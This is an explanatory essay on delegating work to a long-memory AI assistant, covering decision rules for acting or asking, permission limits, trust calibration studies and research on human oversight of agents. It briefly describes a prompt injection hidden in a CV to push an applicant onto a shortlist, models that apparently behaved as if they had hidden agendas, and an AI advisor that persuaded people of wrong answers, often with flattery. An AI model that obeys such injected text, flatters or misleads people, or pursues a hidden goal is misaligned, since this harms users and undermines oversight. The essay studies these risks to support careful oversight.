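Suppose that the manager is already answering questions about three workstreams, and each new interruption counts as a loss of 0.5 for her. The assistant should do nothing below 50 per cent and act without asking above about 94 per cent. An uncomfortable consequence of the rule is that a busier manager would get less help in doubtful cases and more actions that she has not approved.

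An assistant can also do less when it is unsure. If LookOut could not work out the exact time of a meeting, it showed the user the relevant week in the calendar and let them do the rest. Horvitz also advised designers to limit the harm from wrong guesses, for example by making them easy to dismiss. When a mistake does less harm, an assistant needs less confidence before acting, so one that holds its letters in an outbox for an hour can reasonably prepare more of them than one that sends them at once.

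The rule depends on a realistic p, and memory can make the assistant's estimate of p more or less accurate. Suppose the assistant remembers the decision in March to drop the faulty instrument's readings, and is 95 per cent confident that the manager still wants them removed. If decisions of that age still hold only 80 per cent of the time, removing the readings has an expected value of −1, not the 0.5 that the assistant calculates. The assistant therefore also needs to know how quickly its memories go out of date.

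### Limits on the assistant's authority

If the assistant judges badly when to act, the manager needs limits that hold anyway. Many systems let software act for a user by giving it a token, a digital credential that lists what it may do. Ibrahim and Li, who work at a Huawei research centre, object that a token's contents stay fixed once a system has issued it, while AI agents take actions that nobody listed in advance and pass work to other agents. They want the system to check each request against the permissions in force at that moment. They also distinguish several kinds of limit, which would work as follows in the hiring round:

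| Limit | Meaning | In the hiring round |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Only certain actions or materials | The assistant can read contact details and the panel's calendars, but not references or interview scores |
| Condition | Only while a stated fact holds | It can invite applicants only once the panel has recorded its shortlist |
| Expiry | Only until a set time | Its access ends on the day the new person accepts the post |
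| Depth | Only so many further handovers | With a depth of 0, it can't pass an applicant's file to any other agent |
| Group approval | Only if several people authorise it | It gets permission to send rejections once two of the three panel members agree |

Delegation without limits amounts to letting the assistant impersonate the manager. Ibrahim and Li propose a scheme in which the assistant could open a file only if someone who may open it had delegated to the assistant, and only while the assistant was working in a session for the area that the file belongs to. In their example, a user, Bob, delegates to an agent for one hour, and the agent can view a folder of design documents that Bob may view. The agent loses access when the hour ends or its session leaves that area. By the same logic, an assistant in a session for the hiring round could not open the folder for the grant report.

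These limits cover files, but a long-memory assistant also keeps its own notes. If it has recorded that an applicant asked for time off for medical treatment, that note can remain after its access to the application expires. The manager would need to set a matching expiry date for the assistant's notes. Ibrahim and Li support their scheme with formal proofs and speed tests on artificial data, but this evidence does not show whether people would choose sensible limits.

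Tomašev and colleagues set limits on delegated work as part of a much larger design, in which AI agents and people bid for tasks in markets, sign automatically enforced contracts and build up reputations. The delegator monitors the work throughout and can move a task to another agent if the first performs badly. A manager with one assistant needs little of this, but some of the rules would apply to her too.

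One way to bound delegated work is to delegate a task only if someone can verify the result, and to keep splitting tasks until that is true. Tomašev and colleagues call this "contract-first decomposition". For example, "list the applicants who do not hold the required licence" can be checked, but "find the best candidates" has no agreed test. The rule is sensible, but it conflicts with one of the main reasons for open delegation. If the manager delegates because she doesn't know the local facts, she may not know enough to check the result either. Some judgements also can't be split into parts that can be checked, such as whether an applicant would work well with the statistician.

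Another rule is to match permissions to the stakes. For routine work that is easy to undo, the assistant could hold a standing permission, such as access to the panel's calendars. For serious or sensitive work, it would get permission only when needed and for that task alone, perhaps after a person approves. This restricts Ferreira's idea of a symbiotic agent, whose mandate continues from one task to the next. The manager could give the assistant a lasting mandate to watch her deadlines and still make it ask permission for each batch of letters. But if it asks too often, she may start approving requests without reading them.

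When an agent delegates part of its task to another agent, Tomašev and colleagues want it to pass on only the permissions that part needs. A travel agent's AI would get the applicants' names and travel dates, not their files. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points in a chain of delegation where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for fresh authority. Since the assistant has no money to pay damages, accepting liability would in practice require a company or an insurer behind it.

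How a system enforces a limit matters as much as what the limit is. Suppose an applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells the assistant to add the application to the shortlist. This is a prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material the AI reads. Ibrahim and Li argue that telling an AI to ignore such instructions does not reliably protect against them once it has powerful tools. The hidden sentence cannot change the shortlist if the system gives the assistant no means of doing so. But when the assistant is allowed to change the shortlist, the request will look valid. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, because the attacker uses the authority given to a deputy, in this case the assistant.

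An AI may also overstep by mistake, without an attacker. Ibrahim and Li trace both problems to permissions that are too broad when the AI acts.

### Formal and real authority

An assistant can also gain influence while staying within every limit. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its economic model of a firm, real authority depends on information. A boss who knows much less than a subordinate will often approve the subordinate's proposal if their interests are reasonably close, because she has no better basis for choosing. She still has the right to refuse, but the subordinate has in effect made the decision.

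The same could happen with a long-memory assistant, although this is an inference from a theory about firms, not a finding about AI. Suppose the assistant proposes each step in analyzing the dataset, and the manager approves or rejects it. In the first month, she remembers the background to eight decisions in ten and takes the assistant's word for the other two. After a year, she has stopped keeping her own notes and remembers the background to three. The assistant now in effect makes the other seven decisions, although nobody has changed its permissions.

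That may suit her if the assistant's proposals are good, because she gets sound decisions for little effort. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the danger is that the subordinate wants something different from the boss. Tomašev and colleagues think most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models behaved as if they had one. But the assistant could mislead her even without a hidden agenda. If it has stored the statistician's case for keeping the faulty instrument's readings but has no record of the technician's case against, it will propose keeping them, and the manager will see no reason to object.

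The manager would still have to answer for the result. Tomašev and colleagues warn against putting people in a "moral crumple zone", where they take the blame for outcomes they could not really control. She could regain some real authority by reading the original files for a few decisions each month, or by making the assistant show the sources behind every proposal, though either would take some of the time she had hoped to save.

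## How does trust come to match what the assistant can do?

A manager who approves an assistant's proposals without remembering the background to them is acting on trust, which may be too high or too low. Engineers met both problems long before chat assistants existed, and Lee and See (2004) give examples of each in *Trust in automation*. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Following Parasuraman and Riley, Lee and See call the first error misuse, or relying on automation inappropriately, and the second disuse, or rejecting what automation can do.

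Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Beliefs about the agent shape trust, trust shapes what the person intends to do, and circumstances affect whether they do it. The research manager might trust the assistant to write a two-line email but write it herself because instructing it would take as long. On the night before the grant deadline, she might submit a budget table she doesn't trust because she has no time to rebuild it. A questionnaire about trust therefore can't show what people will do with an assistant's work.

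Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting automation into three kinds:

- Performance is what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. The manager has seen the assistant book 40 interviews without a clash.
- Process is how the automation works and whether its method suits the task. She knows that the assistant reads the panel's live calendars before it offers a time.
- Purpose is what the designers built the automation for. If they built the assistant to schedule and draft, its good scheduling gives her little reason to let it rank applicants.

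Trust tends to be more stable when it has several grounds rather than one. If the manager knows only that the assistant has never double-booked anyone, one double booking removes her whole reason for trusting it. If she also knows how it books, she may find that the error happened because a panel member changed his calendar a minute after the assistant read it, and keep most of her trust.

People also infer one ground for trust from another, which can mislead them. Suppose the assistant fills in a budget table's total by copying last year's, which happens to be the same. The manager sees the right total and concludes that the assistant adds correctly.

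### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three terms for how well trust matches capability. To illustrate them, suppose the manager expresses her trust as the percentage of the assistant's work she expects to be right.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what the assistant can do. For the grant report, the assistant copies 95 per cent of figures correctly from the accounts. If the manager expects about that rate, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 99.9 per cent, she overtrusts the assistant and may stop looking for the one figure in twenty that is wrong. If she expects 60 per cent, she distrusts it and may retype a table that needed one correction.

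Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose an update raises the share of the assistant's scripts that work from 60 to 95 per cent, but the manager's trust rises only from 75 to 80. Her trust has poor resolution because it rose only slightly after a large improvement.

Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. In the hiring round, the assistant might arrange interviews almost perfectly but often miss the doubts that referees express politely. A manager with high functional specificity would leave the calendars to the assistant and read the references herself. With low functional specificity, she would have one opinion of the whole assistant. If it is right 98 per cent of the time on calendars and 62 per cent on references, and she expects the average of 80 per cent on both, she will trust it too little with calendars and too much with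 references.

Temporal specificity applies the same idea to time. The manager should trust the assistant less about the dataset when it has received no news of it for three weeks, but an answer based on an old note can read just as fluently as one based on a current note.

### Do people stop trusting an assistant that is always wrong?

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people adjust their reliance on an AI over several conversations. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence. One asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, one at a time, and answered each again.

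The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. The researchers mainly measured how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in that conversation. Some participants saw the right answer after every conversation, and others never saw it.

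| Experiment and advisor | Right answers shown? | Switched: helpful | Switched: mixed | Switched: unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI in conversation | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 3: AI in conversation | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |
| 3: AI giving a one-line hint | Yes | 25% | Not tested | 6% |
| 3: AI giving a one-line hint | No | 19% | Not tested | 16% |
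| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | Not tested |
| 4: Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | Not tested |

After exclusions, the experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants. The first three used students, and the fourth used adults recruited online, some of whom played the advisor. Switching was rarer in the third experiment than in the first two, partly because its last question was one that participants had answered correctly and with 95 per cent confidence on average, whereas the last question in the first two was one they were unsure about.

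Participants who saw the right answers relied more on an AI that had been helpful than on one that had been unhelpful, while the AI's record made no significant difference for those who didn't see them. The third experiment is the best evidence that feedback caused this difference, because the researchers assigned feedback at random. Its comparison of helpful and unhelpful AI conversations without feedback included only 97 people, so it could have missed a modest effect. Still, the AI's record had a significantly larger effect with feedback than without it.

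Even with feedback, people adjusted only partly. In the first experiment, participants rated the unhelpful AI's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61 per cent switched to its answer. Their attitude had changed more than their behaviour, which is consistent with Lee and See's distinction between the two.

A good record could also lead people to trust the AI when it was wrong. In the third experiment, the AI was always wrong in the last conversation. Among participants who had seen it give four right answers, 67 per cent of those who had received feedback abandoned a correct answer that they had been very sure of, compared with 38 per cent of those who had not. A manager can learn from feedback how often the assistant is right and still not know which piece of work is wrong.

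People without feedback resisted some false claims. In the early conversations of the second experiment, participants accepted the helpful AI's answer in 83 per cent of disagreements and the unhelpful AI's in 53 per cent. But they did not carry their doubts into the last conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the AI was unreliable. If the manager behaves similarly, correcting an error in one draft may not make her more careful with the next.

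Reliance on the AI was high from the start. In the fourth experiment, participants sided with the AI in 83 per cent of first disagreements, compared with 50 per cent for human advisors. There was only limited evidence that a good record raised reliance further, so people seem to have lost more trust after errors than they gained after successes. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting the AI, but those who reported enjoying effortful thinking were somewhat better.

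These experiments cover the beginning of a working relationship. Each participant had five short conversations in one session and was not paid for correct answers. The AI had been instructed to persuade. An assistant that makes honest mistakes over several months might give the manager more clues.

A survey of everyday use offers some evidence about how longer experience affects trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and its hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. When asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49 per cent reported no change, 20 per cent a small fall and 31 per cent a large one. The survey did not measure how accurate ChatGPT was on each person's tasks, so it can't show whose trust matched its accuracy.

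About 11 per cent of respondents said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when a mistake was acceptable, but only at "70-80%" when it had to be correct. The assistant is no more accurate when a mistake is acceptable, so it makes more sense to keep the same estimate of its accuracy and rely on it less when a mistake would do more harm, as in Horvitz's rule for acting.

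### Which tasks show whether the assistant was right?

Jones and colleagues point out that feedback outside the laboratory often arrives late, reflects several causes at once, or never arrives. The manager's tasks differ widely in this respect:

| Task | When she finds out | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Running code with tests | Within minutes | Whether the code passes |
| Booking interviews | Within days | Whether everyone came at the right time |
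| Filling in the budget table | Weeks later, if the accounts office checks it | Which figures were wrong |
| Drafting a chapter of the grant report | Months later | What the funder thought of the whole report |
| Summarising references | Perhaps a year later | How well the person she hired has done |

Her feedback on the last task is one-sided as well as late. If a poor summary leads the panel to reject a strong applicant, she will probably never learn how well that applicant would have done. Tests of code aren't complete proof either, because code can pass them and still solve the wrong problem. But she will generally learn how well the assistant handles scheduling and code sooner than how well it handles references and prose.

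### How much evidence does trust need?

Even when feedback is prompt and clear, the manager needs many checks to learn how often the assistant makes mistakes. If the assistant gets each task wrong with probability p, the probability that she checks n tasks and finds no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. A short run of clean checks is therefore weak evidence of a low error rate, as with the 30 audited papers in the 2026 meta-analysis.

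A common way to set an upper bound is to find the error rate that would produce such a clean record only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the 95 per cent upper bound is:

p ≈ 3/n

| Checks without an error | Approximate bound, 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
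| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 60 | 5% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% | 1.0% |

Sixty checks without an error therefore support the claim that the assistant errs in fewer than 5 per cent of tasks. If the manager finds one error, she needs 93 checks in total to support the same claim. Participants saw four correct answers from the helpful advisor, which by the exact formula are consistent with an error rate as high as 53 per cent.

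If the record in one workstream is no guide to the others, she needs 60 clean checks in each, or about 180 altogether. Even then, if the true error rate were 5 per cent in all three, there would be about a 13 per cent chance that at least one would show no errors in its 60 checks. To bring that chance below 5 per cent, she would need 80 checks in each, or 240 altogether.

The calculation makes several assumptions, and a long-memory assistant can easily break them:

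- The tasks are independent. If the assistant has stored the wrong budget code, it may make the same error in 20 tables. Equally, 60 letters from one template provide much less evidence than 60 separate pieces of work.
- The future mix of tasks is the same. Sixty correct invitations reveal little about how the assistant writes rejections.
- The assistant does not change. Jones and colleagues had to replace GPT-4.5 with GPT-5 for their fourth experiment because OpenAI had withdrawn the older model. On the same questions, GPT-5 flattered people in 8 per cent of conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5. A long-memory assistant can also change without a new model, because its notes change.
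- The manager notices every error. If she catches only half of them, 60 clean checks support "below 10 per cent", not "below 5 per cent". (How well people check, and whether approval becomes a habit, are questions for the next section.)

At three checks per workstream per week, she would need 20 weeks to complete 60 in each. By then, the hiring round might be over and the model might be different.

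She can save some of this work if the assistant does the same task in the same way across workstreams. For example, if it reads dates from documents the same way in all three, sixty date checks, spread across the workstreams in proportion to their use, could support one claim about how well it reads dates. Those checks would not show how well it handles statistics or writes prose.

### Does trust spread from one function to another?

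People may transfer trust between functions whether or not the evidence justifies it. Keller and Rice (2010), in *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids*, distinguished two patterns. With component-specific trust, a person judges each automated aid by its own record. With system-wide trust, they judge the aids as a group, so one unreliable aid lowers their trust in the others.

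*What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which participants flew a simulated unmanned aircraft and watched two gauges for faults. Each gauge had an automated aid that was 100, 85 or 75 per cent reliable, and participants could accept or ignore its advice. An unreliable aid reduced participants' trust in the reliable one. The sample was small and came from one university, and because there were only two aids, the faulty one made up half the system. But later experiments with four and eight gauges found the same pattern.

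Rice and colleagues also asked 94 people to imagine a flight and 120 people to imagine a rental car. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake, or that the car's low-fuel light was faulty, reported less trust in unrelated devices, such as the autopilot or the brakes, than those who read the same story without the failure. Some of this difference may be reasonable, since a faulty oxygen system could be a sign of poor maintenance. Participants only rated their trust, so these two studies do not show how they would have acted.

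*Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes older experiments by Lee and Moray in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. People's trust in one subsystem could change without affecting their trust in the others. Those experiments ran over several days, while most experiments that found system-wide trust lasted about an hour. Perhaps people learn to tell functions apart with experience, which would help those who use an assistant for months. But the experiments differed in other ways too, and Lopez, Watkins and Pak call for studies that follow trust over time.

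Lopez and colleagues tested whether separate voices help. In their simulated smart home, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a differently named and voiced assistant for each room. All the lights worked perfectly for 12 trials. Then the living-room automation failed 40 per cent of the time for 48 trials, while the other rooms' automation kept working.

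| Trust out of 100 | Before the failures | After the failures |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant, living room | 47 | 21 |
| One assistant, other rooms | 45 to 46 | 63 to 68 |
| Four assistants, living room | 45 | 24 |
| Four assistants, other rooms | 44 to 46 | 41 to 43 |

With four voices, only trust in the living-room automation changed significantly. With one voice, trust also changed in the other rooms, where it rose, perhaps because the failures made the working rooms look better by comparison. Those rooms worked perfectly, so the rise brought trust closer to what the automation could do, and keeping trust separate for each room did not make it better calibrated here. The number of voices did not significantly affect how often students used the automation. These results are weak support for giving the manager a separately named assistant for each workstream.

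Research on language models suggests that trust can spread from one task to another. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports, from controlled simulations, that when belief in the AI was 10 points higher after one task, the starting belief for the next was about 3 to 4 points higher, even when the tasks were unrelated. If the same rate held for the manager, a good month of scheduling that raised her trust by 30 points would raise her starting trust in the assistant's summaries of references by about 9 to 12. She might then rely on it more for the summaries, the task on which she gets the least feedback.

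An error in one task can justify trusting the assistant less in others, but how much less depends on what caused it. If the assistant used an outdated decision in the analysis because it never checks the age of its notes, the manager should also doubt what it remembers about the grant report and the hiring round. If it chose the wrong statistical test, she has little reason to doubt its interview bookings. To tell these cases apart, she needs to know why the assistant was wrong.

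### Can confidence scores and explanations help?

Designers have tried to give people that kind of information. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) covers methods that include confidence scores, explanations and warning signals. It also describes two early studies that give mixed support for telling people how reliable a system is. In 1994, Bauhs and Cooke found that information about an expert system made users' confidence in it better calibrated but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. In 2008, Wang and co-authors (not the Alibaba team) tested an aid for identifying targets in combat. People who knew how reliable the aid was trusted and relied on it more than people who didn't.

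Unlike an overall record, a confidence score could show the manager which piece of work to check. It helps only if the scores are accurate, meaning that about nine in ten of the answers the assistant marks "90 per cent sure" are right. By the 3/n rule, she would need to check about 300 answers marked "99 per cent sure" and find no errors to support an error rate below 1 per cent.

Explanations may make an answer more convincing without making it easier to judge. In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI was wrong in every last conversation. When it could discuss the question, 42 per cent of participants switched to its answer, compared with 17 per cent when it gave a one-line hint. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion, but the researchers did not vary it at random, so they can't show that it was the cause.

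Discussion also helped people recognise some false claims. In the earlier conversations without feedback, the AI won 81 per cent of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 48 per cent when it argued for the wrong one. One-line hints showed no such advantage, winning 25 per cent when right and 32 per cent when wrong. Across the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that a true claim had an advantage of about 17 percentage points among people who were 90 per cent confident in their own answer, but only about 1 point among people who were 50 per cent confident. An explanation may therefore help the manager least when she asks about something she doesn't know.

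An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right. In several conversations about the billiard ball, GPT-5 argued for the correct answer but gave a height for Mount Everest on the shrunken Earth that was several times too large. Participants also could not tell why an advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, they thought the unhelpful AI was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have followed instructions to mislead them, so they had learned about its performance but not what Lee and See call its purpose.

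Another approach is to adjust the explanation to how much the person trusts the assistant. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that generates ten answers with reasons. It shows a reason for its chosen answer when the user's trust is low, and a reason for the alternative when trust is high. This could prompt an overtrusting manager to think again, but the assistant needs a measure of how much she trusts it. It also has no reason for an alternative to show her if all ten answers agree, which could happen when it repeats the same mistake.

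Seeing the right answers changed reliance in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, so the manager could create some feedback of her own. She might ask the assistant to repeat a calculation that the statistician has already verified, or to rebuild last year's budget table from the original invoices. At five minutes each, 180 such checks would take 15 hours. She would have to keep the finished versions out of the assistant's memory, because otherwise it could look up the answers instead of working them out.

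## Can people still check the work as they delegate more of it?

A run of clean checks means little if the manager misses most of the errors. If she catches only one mistake in seven, 60 clean checks are consistent with an error rate as high as about 34 per cent, compared with 5 per cent if she catches every mistake. The share she catches may also fall over time. As she hands over more of the grant report, she has more to check, less practice at writing reports and less idea of what this one should contain.

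### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how better automation can make the remaining human work harder. The paper is about industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Bainbridge argues that designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of other tasks. Typically, the operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong.

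People are bad at watching for rare failures. Bainbridge cites vigilance research in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Plants tried to keep operators attentive by making them write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The manager can likewise press an approval button without reading what she is approving.

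Taking over is difficult too, because the operator has lost practice. After months of monitoring, someone who used to run the plant smoothly by hand may overcorrect like a beginner. The operator's knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" former manual operators' skills that later generations would not have.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. The manager has a similar problem when she opens the dataset after three weeks and has to decide whether a script dropped the right readings. She may have the skill to judge this but need an hour with the files first.

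Bainbridge also asks how anyone can supervise a computer that makes better decisions than they do. If designers install it because human judgement is inadequate, the operator has no good basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept.

Ironically, the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in operator training, because their operators so rarely have to step in. An assistant that gets one budget table in 200 wrong saves a manager far more work than one that gets every second table wrong, but it also gives her less practice at catching errors, so she may be less prepared when a table is wrong.

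Some of this argument applies less to office work. Plant operators may have minutes or seconds to respond, but the manager can usually take an evening to reread a report. Bainbridge accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not rushed. Her points about lost practice and missing background do not depend on speed, so they apply more directly to the manager.

Attention can also fail because people are busy. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on two related problems. Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little. Automation bias means making mistakes by relying on an imperfect aid, either by missing a problem it did not flag or by following its wrong advice. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks and their manual work competes with the automated task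 for attention. The manager ordinarily works under these conditions, since she uses an assistant so that she can attend to something else.

They found both problems in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. The experiments predate today's assistants, but they are a good reason to doubt that a reminder to "check carefully" would prevent these problems in the hiring round.

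### Approving one action at a time

Recent data from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, suggest that approval does become a habit. Claude Code can run commands and change files on a user's computer, and by default it used to require the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

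These two figures cannot show that users had stopped reading the prompts. Most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands, which an attentive user would also approve. Users can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, but they rarely have a preference about a command that lists some files. Measuring attention requires prompts that users should reject.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. "Auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it judges risky, blocked 937 of the same commands,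 or 89 per cent.

Anthropic also gives the number of commands that only one of them stopped, and the rest of this table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check let it through | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The second row shows that these testers would have added little to the automated check. They stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. If every command had needed to pass both the check and the tester, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

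Testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like fading attention, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it did not, the testers who saw many prompts first may have been people who clicked through faster from the start.

Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans that month, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. A programmer whose own files were at risk, or a manager whose name was on the letters, might have read more carefully.

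The comparison also doesn't show how often the automated check blocks safe commands. A check that blocked every command would stop all the dangerous ones but be useless. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, but not how many of those blocks were mistaken. The study is therefore better evidence that people miss dangerous requests than that the automated check can stop them without blocking too many safe ones.

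Anthropic also examined real user sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. In addition, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

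Users also found ways to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. If the manager's assistant asked her about every letter to every applicant, she might look for a way to turn the prompts off.

Careless approval undermines the case for asking at all. Horvitz's rule favoured a question over a wide range of confidence, but only on the assumption that the manager always answers correctly. Take the same action as before, which gains 1 if she wants it and loses 9 if she doesn't, with a loss of 0.2 for the interruption. Now suppose that she approves everything she wants but, like the testers, stops only 13.6 per cent of what she doesn't want. If the assistant is 80 per cent confident, asking is worth:

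0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.864 × 9 − 0.2 ≈ −0.96

Asking would have been worth 0.6 if the answers were perfect. Doing nothing is worth 0, so that is the better choice here. Asking is not the best choice at any level of confidence, because the assistant does better to act without asking above 90 per cent and to do nothing below it. The manager would have to stop more than about 22 per cent of unwanted actions for asking to be the best choice at some level of confidence.

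A user may well check a rejection letter to someone she interviewed, but it is less certain that she will still be checking after 50 requests to rename files or move calendar entries.

### Does attention fade, or does it move?

Low attention to prompts would matter less if people were checking the work in some better way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, offers some support for this more hopeful reading. Among Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20 per cent of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

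Anthropic concluded that experienced users had changed how they supervised Claude. New users approved each step in advance, so they had little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and stepped in when something needed correcting.

Interruptions are an imperfect sign of vigilance, because someone who stops an agent for being slow hasn't necessarily checked its work. When Anthropic had Claude classify why users interrupted it, 32 per cent of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

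The difference between new and experienced users has other possible explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's default settings push new users towards approving each step. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the start.

The study's main limitation is that it did not count the errors users missed. Experienced users let about 91 per cent of turns run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those turns needed interrupting. Anthropic also warns that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before releasing it, so the findings may not apply to work such as summarising references.

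The agent may catch some problems itself. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. But Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments, and an agent can't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognise.

Interviews give a better idea of where people direct their attention. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents in July and August 2025. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described four kinds of oversight, which would have close equivalents in the hiring round:

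| Kind of oversight | What developers did | In the hiring round |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Wrote standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions | Bar the assistant from contacting referees |
| Joint planning | Agreed on a plan with the agent and split the task into small parts | Settle the order of interviews and the wording of each letter |
| Live monitoring | Watched the agent work and stopped it if necessary | Watch the assistant book the rooms |
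| Review afterwards | Read the code, ran tests and asked for repairs | Check the finished schedule against the panel's calendars |

The interviewed developers rarely monitored agents live, and most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning. This seems at odds with Anthropic's description of experienced users who actively watch their agents. However, these developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had less reason to watch. Some also found it ineffective to correct an agent partway through. One usually had to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start again.

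The developers put more effort into planning and review. One reported learning "as a hard lesson" not to leave an agent completely alone, because it would make an important technical decision in one part of a project, forget it hours later and make a different one elsewhere. Agreeing on the design first reduced the repairs needed later.

The developers were slow to review the code because they had not written it. One spent a long time trying to understand it just to make a change about as small as a new font size. Each time the agent repaired something, they also had to review the code again in case it had changed anything else. The manager would face the same problem if she asked for a shorter introduction to the grant report and had to check whether the assistant had also altered the figures.

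To save time, developers used shortcuts, which Dhanorkar and colleagues describe as reasonable adaptations to having too much to read. These vary in how much protection they offer:

- They treated the agent's plan as a guide to what it had done. This works only if the agent followed the plan.
- They trusted code that passed its tests. One participant would have stopped reading the code altogether if people took full responsibility for the tests, which moves the work of checking to the tests themselves.
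- They skimmed the output, the agent's explanation or its summary of changes. This can reveal a missing file but easily miss a subtle error.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One participant released a feature written in Go, a programming language he or she had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

The last shortcut is the most worrying because people who use it rely on the agent most when they are least able to judge it. One developer gave the same request to two agents and trusted the result more when they agreed, but this check helps only if the agents make different mistakes.

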